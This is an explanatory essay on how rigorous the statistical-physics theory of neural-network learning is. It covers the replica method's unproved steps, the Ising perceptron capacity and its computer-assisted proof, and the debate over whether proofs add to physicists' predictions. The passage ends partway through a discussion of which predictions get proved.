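# How much mathematical rigor matters for statistical-physics theories of learning

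## How statistical physics predicts the performance of a learning system

The statistical physics of learning uses methods from the study of magnets and glasses to predict how well a learning system will perform. These materials contain many interacting particles, and since the 1980s physicists have applied the same methods to neural networks, which contain many adjustable weights. A typical result is a formula that gives the error on new data in terms of the number of examples, the number of weights and the amount of noise.

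Many of these formulas rest on steps that nobody has justified. A derivation is rigorous if it proves the result completely from stated assumptions. A heuristic derivation also produces a definite formula, but at least one of its steps lacks a proof. Mathematicians have proved many of the heuristic formulas, often decades later, and researchers disagree about what the proofs added. The disagreement is about a few specific steps in the calculation, so the calculation has to be explained first.

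### Teacher, student and the high-dimensional limit

Physicists who study learning usually start with artificial data. They choose a rule, called the teacher, and use it to label randomly drawn inputs. A second model, the student, must learn the rule from these labelled examples. *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (Lauditi, Troiani and Mézard, 2023) describes a standard version. The teacher is a vector t of d numbers. For each input x, it takes the inner product t·x, applies a fixed function (the sign function gives the classic perceptron) and adds Gaussian noise. The student has its own vector w of d weights, and training picks the w that minimizes the squared mismatch with the labels plus a penalty on large weights. Because the theorist knows t, the student's error can be defined exactly as how far w is from t.

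Two variants are common. In the Bayes-optimal setting, the student is given the distributions that generated the teacher and the data, but not the teacher itself. The student's posterior average then has the lowest possible mean squared error. In the other variant, coin flips determine the labels instead of a teacher, so there is no rule to learn and the question is how many random labels a network can fit. The network's capacity is the largest ratio of examples to weights at which it can fit every label.

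The calculations apply to the high-dimensional limit, in which the number of examples n and the number of weights d grow without bound while the ratio α = n/d stays fixed. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers on High-Dimensional Gaussian Mixture*, points out that for convex losses the test error in this limit does not depend on which training set the student received. Each value of α then has a single test error, which a theory can try to compute.

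Classical learning theory instead seeks a guarantee, usually an upper bound on the error that holds for every data distribution, including the worst one. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write that such worst-case guarantees often fail to explain how networks with more weights than training examples behave in practice. The statistical-physics calculation gives a value for the error rather than a bound, but it assumes a particular data distribution.

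### The partition function and the free energy

Let L(w) be the training loss of a student with weights w. Physicists treat it as an energy and give each w a probability proportional to exp(−βL(w)). The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 all weight vectors are equally likely, and as β goes to infinity only those with the lowest loss survive. For the probabilities to add up to one, the theorist must divide by

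Z = ∫ exp(−βL(w)) dw,

which physicists call the partition function. Bayesian statistics produces an object of the same form, with the posterior distribution in place of the physicist's distribution over weights.

The free energy is the average of log Z over training sets, divided by d, up to a sign and a factor of β that vary by convention. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, by Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, explains for newcomers how to get the test error from it. If O(w) is the test error of a student with weights w, the method adds J·O(w) to the exponent inside Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to J at J = 0 is then exactly the average of O over the student's possible weights. Differentiating the average of log Z over training sets in the same way therefore gives the average test error.

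The theory averages log Z rather than Z because the mean of Z can be far from its typical value. Bordelon and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins. If Y is 2 raised to the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, a typical run gives about 50 heads and a Y near 2^50. The mean of Y is 1.5^100, about 360 times larger, because rare runs with many heads dominate it. The base-2 logarithm of Y is the number of heads, and its mean of 50 matches a typical run. Z also behaves like a product of many random factors, so its mean reflects training sets that are very unlikely to be drawn.

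A magnet without any randomness in its energy shows what the theorist hopes to achieve. Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, opens with the Curie-Weiss model: d spins, each +1 or −1, each interacting equally with all the others and with an outside field h. The energy depends on the spins only through their average m. The number of arrangements with a given m grows like exp(d·S(m)), where S is an entropy, so the probability of m is proportional to exp(d·φ(m)) with

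φ(m) = βm²/2 + βhm + S(m).

As d grows, almost all the probability concentrates at the value of m that maximizes φ. This value solves m = tanh(β(m + h)), so one equation in one unknown replaces a sum over 2^d arrangements. Every step has an elementary proof, which Loureiro sets as an exercise. Physicists call a summary quantity like m an order parameter.

In a learning problem, the energy depends on random data, and the theory requires averaging a logarithm over that data. This average is almost always too hard to compute directly, so the replica method avoids averaging the logarithm itself.

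### The replica method, step by step

The method starts from an identity:

E[log Z] = lim (n → 0) of (1/n) log E[Z^n].

Here E is the average over training sets. The two fields use n for different things, so this section uses n for the exponent and writes the number of examples as αd. The identity holds because the derivative of log E[Z^n] with respect to n at n = 0 is E[log Z], provided the moments near n = 0 are finite.

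For a whole number n, Z^n is the partition function of n copies of the student, called replicas, all trained on the same data. Its average over the data is manageable. With Gaussian inputs, each example x enters only through the numbers t·x, w₁·x, …, w_n·x, which are jointly Gaussian with covariances given by the inner products among the weight vectors. The αd examples are independent, so the average over all of them is the average over one, raised to the power αd. The replicas are independent for any given training set, but averaging over the data couples them because they share it.

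All that remains of the d-dimensional vectors is a small table of inner products, the overlap matrix Q, with entries Q_ab = w_a·w_b/d, together with each replica's overlap with the teacher, w_a·t/d. The moment becomes an integral over these overlaps,

E[Z^n] ≈ ∫ exp(d·Φ_n(Q)) dQ,

where Φ_n has an entropy part, which counts the weight vectors with the given overlaps, and an energy part, proportional to α, which measures how well they fit the examples. It is the Curie-Weiss calculation again with a matrix where m used to be. For large d the integral follows the largest value of its exponent, and the theorist replaces the integral with that value. This is the saddle-point method.

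This step relies on an unproved exchange of limits. The original problem takes n → 0 at a fixed size d and then d → ∞, but the saddle-point method requires taking d → ∞ first, at a fixed n. *Connection between Annealed Free Energy and Belief Propagation on Random Factor Graph* (2011) states explicitly that the formula follows if the exchange is admissible. Most papers exchange the limits without comment.

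Next the theorist has to find the best Q. No general solution exists, and a matrix with n rows makes no sense as n goes to zero, so the theorist guesses its form. The simplest guess, called replica symmetry, is that all replicas are alike, so every diagonal entry of Q equals one number r and every off-diagonal entry equals another number q. Bordelon and colleagues motivate this guess in the second part of their tutorial by supposing that the replicas scatter around a common center μ with independent noise. Independent noise vectors in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so any two different replicas have almost the same overlap, which comes from μ.

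The guess fails when the loss has many separate valleys. Two replicas in the same valley overlap more than two in different valleys, so one number q cannot describe both cases. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking, and they have an established procedure for detecting it and building more elaborate matrices. According to Loureiro, replica symmetry provably holds for convex losses and in the Bayes-optimal setting. In the latter, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from another draw from the student's posterior, so the overlap between two replicas must equal the overlap between a replica and the teacher.

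Under the symmetric guess, n appears in the formula only as an ordinary variable. For example, a sum over pairs of replicas becomes n(n − 1)/2 times a number. The theorist then lets n take any real value and sends it to 0. This step, the continuation from integers, is also unproved, because the derivation assumed that n counts copies and so applies only to positive integers.

The choice of saddle point is also unsettled. When n is a whole number, the theorist takes the one with the largest exponent. When n is between 0 and 1, the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, is negative, so a maximum can turn into a minimum and the rule is no longer justified. The theorist then has only an equation for stationary points, which may have several solutions. According to Loureiro, in problems where the final formula has been proved, the correct solution is a maximum over some of the order parameters and a minimum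 over the others.

Loureiro thinks extra work can repair most of the manipulations, but not the exchange of limits or the continuation. Accepting these two steps gives a method that covers a wider range of problems than any single rigorous technique he knows of.

### What a finished calculation looks like

Bordelon and colleagues carry the recipe through for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on the squared weights. The teacher is linear, with weights of mean square 1, and the labels carry noise of variance σ². The prediction for the error on new inputs is

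error = (κ² + σ²α) / ((κ + α)² − α), with κ = ½[1 + λ − α + √((1 + λ − α)² + 4λα)].

As λ shrinks to zero, this simplifies to (1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) for α below 1 and to σ²/(α − 1) for α above 1. With σ² = 0.1, the error is 0.6 when there are half as many examples as weights. It rises to 1.0 at α = 0.9, the same error a student would get by always answering zero, and to 9.9 at α = 0.99. Past the peak, it falls to 1.0 at α = 1.1 and 0.1 at α = 2. More data therefore makes the student worse as α approaches 1 from below, and a moderate penalty λ removes the peak. A bound that shrinks steadily as examples accumulate cannot show this peak. The tutorial compares the formula with simulations using 800 weights, and other researchers have analyzed the same problem with random-matrix theory, which does not require replicas.

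### The cavity method and approximate message passing

The cavity method reaches the same quantities without replicas. It removes one variable or one example from the system, calculates how the rest behave without it, and then puts it back. Lauditi and colleagues present it in the form of belief propagation, an algorithm in which variables and examples exchange messages. A message is the probability distribution that a variable would have if one particular example were missing. The resulting equations are exact on a network of interactions without loops. A perceptron's network has many loops because every example interacts with every weight, but each interaction is weak, of order 1/√d. If the weights respond almost independently to the missing piece, the central limit theorem applies and every message becomes Gaussian, fully described by its mean and variance. This near-independence is a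 heuristic assumption, and it fails in roughly the same circumstances as replica symmetry.

This line of thought leads to approximate message passing (AMP). Tracking one message for every pair of weight and example takes a lot of computation, so AMP keeps only one estimate per weight and one per example. This simplification alone would introduce an error, because the algorithm reuses the same data in every round and its estimates become correlated with those data. The Onsager term corrects for this by subtracting the correlation at each step. The errors then stay Gaussian from round to round, so one can compute the algorithm's average behavior from a few scalar equations, called state evolution, without running it. Loureiro shows that these equations match the replica saddle-point equations except for the time index. Bayati and Montanari proved state evolution for the linear case in 2011,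 so AMP connects the heuristic formulas to something mathematicians can check.

### An example in which the continuation fails

The step from whole n to n = 0 could go wrong, and we can test it on a simple example that involves no learning system. Let Z = e^g, where g is normal with mean 0 and variance s². The average of log Z is the average of g, which is 0. The replica recipe gives the same answer: E[Z^n] = exp(n²s²/2), so (1/n) log E[Z^n] = ns²/2, which goes to 0 as n does.

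Now multiply the density of g by 1 + sin(2πg/s²). The factor is never negative and the density still integrates to one, so this is a legitimate distribution. Its moments are

E[Z^n] = exp(n²s²/2) · [1 + exp(−2π²/s²) · sin(2πn)].

The sine is zero at every whole number n, so all the integer moments are the same as before and the recipe again gives 0. But the sine has a nonzero slope at n = 0, and the true average of log Z is 2π·exp(−2π²/s²). For s² = 1 this is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, too small for any simulation to detect. For s² = 20 it is about 2.3, half a standard deviation of g.

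The case s² = 1 goes back to the statistician Heyde in 1963. *レプリカ法における解析接続について* (Tanaka, 2007), a Japanese survey of the continuation problem, applies Heyde's case to replicas and adds an example closer to physics, in which two spins have a random coupling J. The same kind of sine factor in the distribution of J leaves every integer moment of the partition function Z unchanged but, unless J is centered on zero, shifts the average of log Z. Its English companion, *Moment Problem in Replica Method* (Tanaka, 2007), concludes from such examples that the replica method cannot be justified unconditionally.

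The replica method's use of integer moments to find the average of log Z can be justified under some conditions. If Z is bounded, its integer moments determine its distribution completely. By Carlson's theorem, it is also enough that E[Z^n] grows no faster than exp(kn) for some constant k. Log-normal moments grow like exp(n²s²/2), which is too fast, and Tanaka notes that the moments of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the standard model of a spin glass, also fail this condition. Z is bounded in many learning problems because a training loss is normally zero or positive. With a normalized prior over the weights, Z then lies between 0 and 1, and the exact integer moments determine the average of log Z at any finite size.

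That does not close the gap, because the replica calculation uses only the leading behavior of the moments as d → ∞, not their exact values, and taking this limit can itself introduce an error. *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models* (2008) separates the two difficulties. Even where the continuation is unique at every finite size, the limiting function of n may have a kink. Tanaka reports that Ogure and Kabashima found one between n = 0 and n = 1 in a version of the random energy model, a simple spin glass whose energy levels are independent random numbers. A formula fitted at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on can therefore be right above the kink and wrong at n = 0. The sine factor was contrived to cause trouble, but Tanaka stresses that this model was not.

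Exchanging the limits is the milder of the two problems. In 1979 van Hemmen and Palmer observed that log E[Z^n] is always a convex function of n. If its limit per unit of size exists and has a continuous slope at n = 0, the order of the limits makes no difference. But the theorist also needs the value of that limit between the whole numbers, which convexity does not determine.

The replica method's continuation from integer n to real n can sometimes be avoided. *Exponential functionals of Brownian motion and disordered systems* calls this step "in general mathematically ill-founded" and then treats a model that doesn't need it, because an integral formula gives the moments for every real n ≥ 0. *Replica approach to mean-variance portfolio optimization* (2016) also calls the continuation the method's weak point, but conjectures that it is safe when the objective is convex, because a problem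 with a single solution allows only one result. This is a plausibility argument, though it fits the one broad class of problems for which Loureiro and coauthors later proved the replica formula, convex losses on Gaussian data.

The log-normal example exposes a gap in the argument behind the replica method, but it is not evidence that the method usually fails. Takahashi writes that most replica predictions agree with experiments, and that researchers trust the method for this reason although parts of it remain unproved. The mathematician Michel Talagrand, whom Tanaka quotes, was less enthusiastic and saw it as little more than "a way to guess the correct formula". Takahashi's paper presents the results it derives with replicas under the heading "Prediction", which suits both views.

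## What counts as rigor, from a calculation to a machine-checked proof

A replica formula starts out as a guess that physicists have good reasons to trust, and some formulas have stayed at that stage for decades. Several grades of justification lie between the guess and a theorem. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A heuristic derivation, such as a replica calculation.
2. A heuristic derivation with outside support. Simulations agree with the formula, or a second heuristic, such as the cavity method, leads to the same one.
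3. A conditional theorem, which is a complete proof that starts from an unproved hypothesis. The hypothesis is often an inequality about an explicit function, and it looks true on a plot.
4. A computer-assisted proof with certified arithmetic. Instead of a rounded number, the program computes an interval that must contain the true value. If the whole interval lies below zero, the value is negative.
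5. A full proof, in which people can follow every step on paper.
6. A formal proof, written in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every inference mechanically.

The order is not strict, since a short certified computation can be more reliable than a very long paper proof that few people have read. Outside support also varies in strength. The replica and cavity methods tend to fail together, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Simulations have limited precision, and none would have caught the error of 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the log-normal example of the previous section.

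Even with a formal proof, a person has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), a paper in algebra, an AI system called AxiomProver received the conjecture in ordinary language with a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean. It returned one file with the formal statement and another with the formal proof. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to read that statement and decide whether it is Fel's conjecture. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude拿下概率论「圣杯」，AI跨过菲尔兹奖终点线*, a Chinese press report from 2026, Anthropic's Claude model has since produced a Lean proof of the central conjecture of percolation theory, a subject close to statistical physics that studies how liquid seeps through a random porous material.

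### Derivation error and model error

All six grades concern derivation errors, where a formula is wrong for its own model. A correct proof rules these out, but it does not address model errors, where the formula is right for its model and the model differs from the system someone wants to understand.

The ridge-regression formula from the previous section is very unlikely to contain a derivation error, because random-matrix theory covers the same problem without replicas. But the formula assumes a linear teacher and unstructured inputs. Someone who applies it to hospital records may get the wrong test error at every value of α, even if the formula has been proved.

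Simulations have the same limitation when they use artificial data. A physicist who trains a student network on Gaussian inputs and finds the error the theory predicted has tested the derivation, but needs real data to test whether the model describes learning outside the simulation.

### The Ising perceptron and a capacity above the possible maximum

Work on the Ising perceptron has moved through most of these grades since 1988. This perceptron has d weights, each either +1 or −1, and has to fit n random Gaussian inputs with coin-flip labels. Multiplying each input by its label reduces the task to finding a weight vector w such that g·w ≥ 0 for each of n random Gaussian vectors g. The capacity is the largest ratio α = n/d at which such a w exists.

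A short counting argument shows that the capacity is at most 1. For any fixed w, g·w is equally likely to be positive or negative, so w satisfies all n conditions with probability 2^(−n). There are 2^d weight vectors, so the expected number of solutions is 2^(d−n). The probability that at least one solution exists cannot exceed this expected number, which goes to zero as d grows when α is above 1.

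Gardner and Derrida applied the replica method to perceptrons of this kind in 1988. Under replica symmetry, the prediction for the typical value of (1/d) log(number of solutions), which Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity Lower Bound for the Ising Perceptron*, write out in full, is

S(α) = −ψ(1−q)/2 + E log(2 cosh(√ψ z)) + α E log H(√q z/√(1−q)).

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, H(x) is the probability that such a variable exceeds x, q is the overlap between two typical solutions, and ψ is an auxiliary parameter. The expression must be stationary in both q and ψ, which gives two equations for them.

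The last step is to find the capacity from this formula. When the weights can take any real value, the set of solutions shrinks to a point as examples accumulate, so the overlap q approaches 1 at capacity. It seems natural to use q → 1 as the criterion for binary weights too. In that limit, one of the stationarity equations reduces to ψ(1−q)² = α/2 and the other to ψ(1−q)² = 2/π. Both hold only if α = 4/π, or about 1.27.

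A capacity of 4/π is impossible because the counting argument shows that the capacity is at most 1. With 1,000 weights, the perceptron would have to fit about 1,273 random examples, but the expected number of solutions at that point is 2^(−273), or about 10^(−82). The value 4/π comes from an error in the derivation, which elementary probability is enough to detect.

Krauth and Mézard found a better criterion in 1989. The number of solutions is a whole number, so if there is at least one, its logarithm cannot be negative. They therefore predicted that the capacity is the value of α at which the formula for S(α) reaches zero, about 0.833, well before q gets to 1. In their replica analysis, as Gong and Li (2026) describe it in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, typical solutions just below capacity sit in tiny clusters that differ from one another in a fixed fraction of the weights.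 Solutions therefore disappear while they are still far apart, which is why the capacity cannot be found by letting q approach 1.

Gong and Li proved a sharper version of this picture, in which a typical solution has no other solution near it. The reason is easiest to see when one weight is flipped. A typical g·w has size about √d, but any solution satisfies about √d of the n conditions only barely, with g·w within order 1 of zero. Flipping one weight changes every g·w by order 1, so it breaks each of these tight conditions with some fixed probability. The probability that all of them still hold is only about exp(−c√d), for some constant c, so it is unlikely that any of the d possible flips gives another solution. For k flips, the probability falls to about exp(−c√(dk)). As long as k is below a small fraction of d, this probability multiplied by the number of ways to choose k weights is still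 small.

This estimate was hard to extend to typical solutions because nobody has controlled the fluctuations in the total number of solutions. Gong and Li avoided the problem by making the number of conditions random, which makes certain events independent. Their proof is complete, needs no numerical hypotheses, and holds at every α above zero.

### Two theorems with a condition attached

The capacity itself was much harder to prove. *Ising perceptron capacity threshold*, an online table of known bounds, lists Kim and Roche's 1998 bound of 0.9963 as the first explicit improvement on the counting bound. The next one listed is 0.847, which Altschuler and Tikhomirov obtained in *A note on the capacity of the Binary perceptron* (2024) by completing an argument that Krauth and Mézard had outlined in 1989.

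Counting gives the wrong answer because the mean number of solutions is misleading, as in the coin example of the previous section. At α = 0.9 the mean is an enormous 2^(0.1d), but a typical data set has no solution. Huang (2024), in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, traces this to the barycenter, the average of all solutions, which lies far from zero and moves with the data. Rare data sets with an unusual barycenter have so many solutions that they dominate the mean.

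Ding and Sun dealt with this by locating the barycenter before counting. They run AMP on the data for a fixed number of rounds, which gives an estimate of where the barycenter is. Then they count only the solutions that have prescribed inner products with the AMP estimates. Call this restricted count X. For any X that is never negative,

P(X > 0) ≥ (E X)² / E(X²).

If E(X²) is at most a constant times (E X)², the probability that solutions exist stays above a positive constant as d grows. Computing E(X²) means counting pairs of solutions, grouped by a number λ that measures how similar the two solutions are. The bound holds if pairs at λ = 0, which have nothing in common beyond their shared location, dominate the count. Ding and Sun therefore needed an explicit function of λ to be negative everywhere except at λ = 0 and λ = 1. Assuming this, they proved that the capacity is at least the value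 Krauth and Mézard had predicted.

They checked the condition with ordinary numerical integration, stated that the check was not rigorous, and planned to replace it in a later version. The online table still lists the 2025 journal version as conditional. They also proved only that solutions exist with positive probability. Xu, and also Nakajima and Sun, proved in separate work that the transition is sharp, so a positive probability at every ratio below the threshold implies a probability close to one.

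The same method cannot give an upper bound, because showing that no solutions exist requires counting all of them, and without the restriction the AMP calculation becomes an optimization over more and more variables. Huang reversed the order by first picking a barycenter and a companion vector for the conditions, then drawing data for which this pair satisfies the equations physicists expect. These equations are linear in the data, so the data remain Gaussian, and the mean number of solutions depends on an optimization over only two variables. Most of the paper shows that an event with vanishing probability in this artificial model also has vanishing probability in the real one.

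Huang's upper bound equals Ding and Sun's lower bound, but it too depends on a condition, that an explicit function of two variables does not exceed zero anywhere on the plane. Huang's plots suggested that the function peaks at (1, 0), where it equals zero.

By 2024, a question about 2^d random weight vectors had been reduced to whether one curve and one surface stay below zero. The plots probably convinced most people who saw them, but a plot samples only finitely many points, and a small violation would be hardest to see near a point where the function touches zero.

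### Checking the remaining inequalities

*The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) credits the last step to a computer-assisted proof in a July 2026 preprint by Shmalo. Shmalo's preprint claims to verify both conditions and places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

Shmalo's proof uses Arb, a software library that stores each number as a midpoint with an error radius and keeps track of the radius through every operation. Huang's condition covers an infinite plane, so the proof changes coordinates to map the plane onto a bounded region. The program cuts this region into about 3,300 cells and certifies in each one that an upper bound for the function is below zero.

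This cannot work near the peak, because the function equals zero there, so any interval around its value contains zero and the sign stays undecided. The proof instead follows rays outward from the peak. Along each ray it bounds the function from above by another function that starts at zero with zero slope, and certifies that this second function curves downward, so it cannot rise above zero. This part needs 16,543 separate pieces. The proof handles Ding and Sun's one-variable condition similarly, certifying signs directly on most of the range and using derivatives near λ = 0.

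The computer certifies only these inequalities. Arguments on paper connect them to the conditions of Ding, Sun and Huang, so the proof is computer-assisted but not formal.

AI systems did most of the work. Anthropic's Fable 5 developed the main mathematical ideas and wrote most of the code and the first manuscript, and OpenAI's Codex audited and repaired the result. Both ran unattended for long sessions. Shmalo set the goal, supervised the runs, reviewed the mathematics and takes responsibility for it.

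Shmalo also reports two bugs that cross-checks caught before the final runs. An early integration rule gave error radii that were too small, which was discovered when a separate high-precision calculation landed outside the supposedly guaranteed interval. The other bug was a plus sign that should have been a minus in a second derivative. Arb could not have detected either bug, because it guarantees the arithmetic but does not check whether the programmer typed the right formula.

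Other researchers have accepted the proof. Jo and Lee use Shmalo's interval, Gong and Li count the prediction as confirmed, and Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, write that the numerical conditions "were later verified", citing Shmalo together with Nakajima's *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025). But citations are not independent checks, and the audit by Codex was part of the same project. Shmalo published the programs and certificates, so anyone can re-run them, but no outside group seems to have reported doing so. A re-run would also test only the computation. Someone still has to read the paper arguments and compare the formulas in the code with those of Ding, Sun and Huang.

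If the proof holds up, it rules out a derivation error in the 1989 value, but not a mismatch between the model and real data. Nakajima and Sun showed that the threshold is the same for a wide class of input distributions, including the random ±1 inputs that Krauth and Mézard used, so the theorem covers many models. But all of these models have independent input entries, whereas the pixels in a photograph and the words in a text depend on each other.

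The capacity also concerns only whether suitable weights exist. Jo and Lee studied procedures that set the weights one at a time, seeing only the matching entry of every example, and cannot revise them later. They proved, again with computer assistance, that the limit for such procedures lies between 0.327 and 0.367. The capacity of 0.833 is therefore more than twice what a network trained this way can store, even though the theorem behind it is correct.

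### Speculation, proof and understanding

The conjectured capacity of the Ising perceptron went more than three decades without a complete proof. In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn started a public argument about such results. Their essay *Theoretical Mathematics* compared mathematical speculation with theoretical physics and gave proof the role that experiments have in physics. Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation but worried about it passing for a finished result, because then the speculator collects the credit, nobody gains much by supplying the proof, and later researchers cannot tell which claims are safe to build on. They proposed that anyone without a proof should write "conjecture" and "predict" instead of "theorem" and "show", and that much of the credit should go to whoever supplies the proof.

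Replies followed in 1994 from mathematicians and from physicists such as Edward Witten and Daniel Friedan. Michael Atiyah accepted many of the points but found the tone too authoritarian, and he feared that mathematics would stagnate without room for bold, loosely argued work. William Thurston, whose own work Jaffe and Quinn had criticized, answered in an essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He held that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding and that theorems are only part of this. His example was the four-color theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought that the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness and reflected a desire to understand why the theorem was true.

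The Ising perceptron partly supports both sides. Mathematicians working on it already follow the labeling rule. Huang, for example, writes that Krauth and Mézard "conjectured" the capacity. The worry about credit looks exaggerated in this case, since the constant is named after the two physicists and several groups still spent years trying to prove it. But a label does little to help readers judge how far to trust a result. Both 4/π and 0.833 came from the same replica-symmetric formula, and either could have been called a conjecture before anyone compared them with the counting bound.

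Thurston's point applies to Shmalo's certificate, whose thousands of cells show that Huang's function stays below zero but not why. Gong and Li's argument is more informative because it shows which feature of binary weights makes the 4/π criterion fail. It also holds for other kinds of constraint and for any independent input entries with mean zero and unit variance.

The philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They call a proof correct if one could turn it into a formal proof, and argue that correctness in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for epistemic value. The perceptron case partly fits both halves of this claim. Krauth and Mézard's outline for the bound of 0.847 was incomplete but useful, since Altschuler and Tikhomirov could build on it 35 years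 later. Readers may learn little from the certificate beyond the sign of a function, even if it is entirely correct. But for someone who only needs the number, correctness matters far more than insight, because a wrong sign like the one in Shmalo's early code could make the number worthless.

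## The case that proofs mostly confirm what physicists already knew

A physicist who already trusts a formula may see little point in proving it. Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, describes the methods behind such formulas as "believed to lead to the correct result in many situations", although physicists derived them without rigorous foundations. Aubin still values the proofs. His thesis collects several theorems that confirm older replica formulas, and he helped prove some of them. In the abstract of her talk *When proofs inspire physics*, his supervisor, the physicist Lenka Zdeborová (2023), describes colleagues who look dismissively at proofs of results "that they have known for a long time", and she argues against their view.

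The dismissive view rests on four claims:

1. When someone finally settles a prediction of this kind, it nearly always turns out to be right.
2. Physicists find their own mistakes without needing proofs.
3. People who wait for a proof learn true things decades late.
4. Proofs take effort that could go into new predictions.

### The record of settled predictions

*Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (2019) describes a common sequence of events: the replica method produces a formula, and later someone proves it by very different techniques. Its example is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, which has d spins, each +1 or −1. The energy of an arrangement σ is

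E(σ) = −(1/√d) Σ g_ij σ_i σ_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs of spins and the g_ij are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Some pairs favor equal spins and others favor opposite ones, and no arrangement can satisfy them all.

In 1979 Giorgio Parisi proposed a formula for the free energy of this model. He divided the replicas into blocks and gave two replicas in the same block a larger overlap than two in different blocks. He then subdivided the blocks without end, so that a function replaces the single overlap q of replica symmetry. As the number of replicas goes to zero, the block sizes become numbers between 0 and 1, so each block contains less than one replica. This calculation looks hard to defend, but the formula is correct. Francesco Guerra proved in 2003 that it bounds the free energy from one side. Talagrand completed the proof in 2006, as Chatterjee (2026) describes in *Michel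 Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*.

Predictions about learning have a similar history. Elizabeth Gardner calculated in 1988 how many random labels a perceptron can fit if its weights are real numbers and the weight vector has a fixed length. This is the spherical perceptron. She also allowed for a margin κ, which is the distance that every example must keep from the decision boundary. Her capacity is

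α(κ) = 1 / E[(z + κ)²; z > −κ],

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and the average counts only values of z above −κ. For κ = 0 the average is 1/2 and the capacity is 2, the value that Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, also give. For κ = 1 the capacity falls to about 0.52. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved the formula in 2003.

Physicists also turned early to students that learn from a teacher. Zdeborová (2021), in *Understanding Machine Learning via Exactly Solvable Statistical Physics Models*, starts with a calculation by Gardner and Derrida from 1989. The teacher in it is a perceptron with weights of ±1, and above about 1.245 examples per weight the best possible student makes no errors. Jean Barbier and colleagues proved this and much more in a paper of 2019. Their theorem covers Bayes-optimal generalized linear models, in which each label depends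 on the input through a single inner product with the teacher's weights. It gives the limit of (1/d) E log Z as

max over m, min over m̂, of Φ_w(m̂) + αΦ_out(m) − m·m̂/2.

The number m is the overlap between the teacher and a typical draw from the student's posterior, and m̂ is an auxiliary variable. Φ_w comes from estimating one weight from one noisy measurement, and Φ_out from predicting one label. Two one-dimensional problems therefore replace a d-dimensional one. The theorem also settles which stationary point to use, a question the replica calculation leaves open.

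In practice, most students minimize a loss rather than compute a posterior. In *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (2020), Gerbelot, Abbara and Krzakala proved a formula that Yoshiyuki Kabashima had derived with replicas in 2008 for convex losses, such as those of logistic regression and support vector machines. The committee machine, a network with a few hidden units that vote on the label, is a fifth case. Schwarze published a replica solution in 1992, and Aubin and several coauthors proved the formula in 2018, under what Aubin's thesis calls a technical assumption.

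| Prediction | Proof | Years between | Hypotheses of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model (Parisi, 1979) | Guerra, 2003; Talagrand, 2006 | 27 | None beyond the model itself |
| Capacity of the spherical perceptron (Gardner, 1988) | Shcherbina and Tirozzi, 2003 | 15 | The margin κ is zero or positive |
| Error of Bayes-optimal generalized linear models (Gardner and Derrida, 1989, for one case) | Barbier and colleagues, 2019 | 30 | The student knows the true distributions; independent inputs; some regularity conditions |
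| Error of the committee machine (Schwarze, 1992) | Aubin and coauthors, 2018 | 26 | The student knows the true distributions; the number of hidden units stays fixed; one technical assumption |
| Error of convex generalized linear models (Kabashima, 2008) | Gerbelot and colleagues, 2020 | 12 | Convex loss and penalty that split into a sum over coordinates; rotationally invariant inputs; the final equations have exactly one solution |

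All five formulas turned out to be right, which is good evidence for the first claim. But some of the confirmations are weaker than they look. The last theorem assumes that its equations have exactly one solution, so anyone who applies it has to check that separately. The capacity of 2 was not news in 1988 either. Thomas Cover had shown in 1965 that a perceptron can fit n random labels with probability

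2^(1−n) · Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

The probability that a perceptron with d weights can correctly classify n random points with random labels is exactly 1/2 at n = 2d, for every d. For large d, it drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as n passes 2d. Gardner's new predictions were the formula for capacity with a margin and the volume of solutions below capacity.

The proofs also don't justify the replica method itself. Talagrand, Barbier et al. and Gerbelot et al. reached the same formulas by other methods, without making the continuation to zero replicas rigorous. The replica method's record gives physicists a reason to trust its next formula, but only in the way they would trust an instrument that has given correct readings before.

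### Which predictions get proved

Past confirmations of physicists' predictions are a good guide to a new prediction only if it resembles the ones already proved, and mathematicians do not choose at random which predictions to prove. Four of the five rows in the table concern problems that are convex or Bayes-optimal. Replica symmetry holds in both settings, and the property that makes the replica calculation safe also makes a proof possible.

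Gerbelot and colleagues' proof uses a relative of AMP, so state evolution gives the algorithm's error at every step. They then show that the algorithm converges to the solution that minimizes the student's loss, so the final error from state evolution must be the student's error. The convergence argument depends on convexity. If the loss had many separate minima, the algorithm might converge to a different one from the student, or not converge at all. Replica symmetry also tends to fail on this kind of loss.

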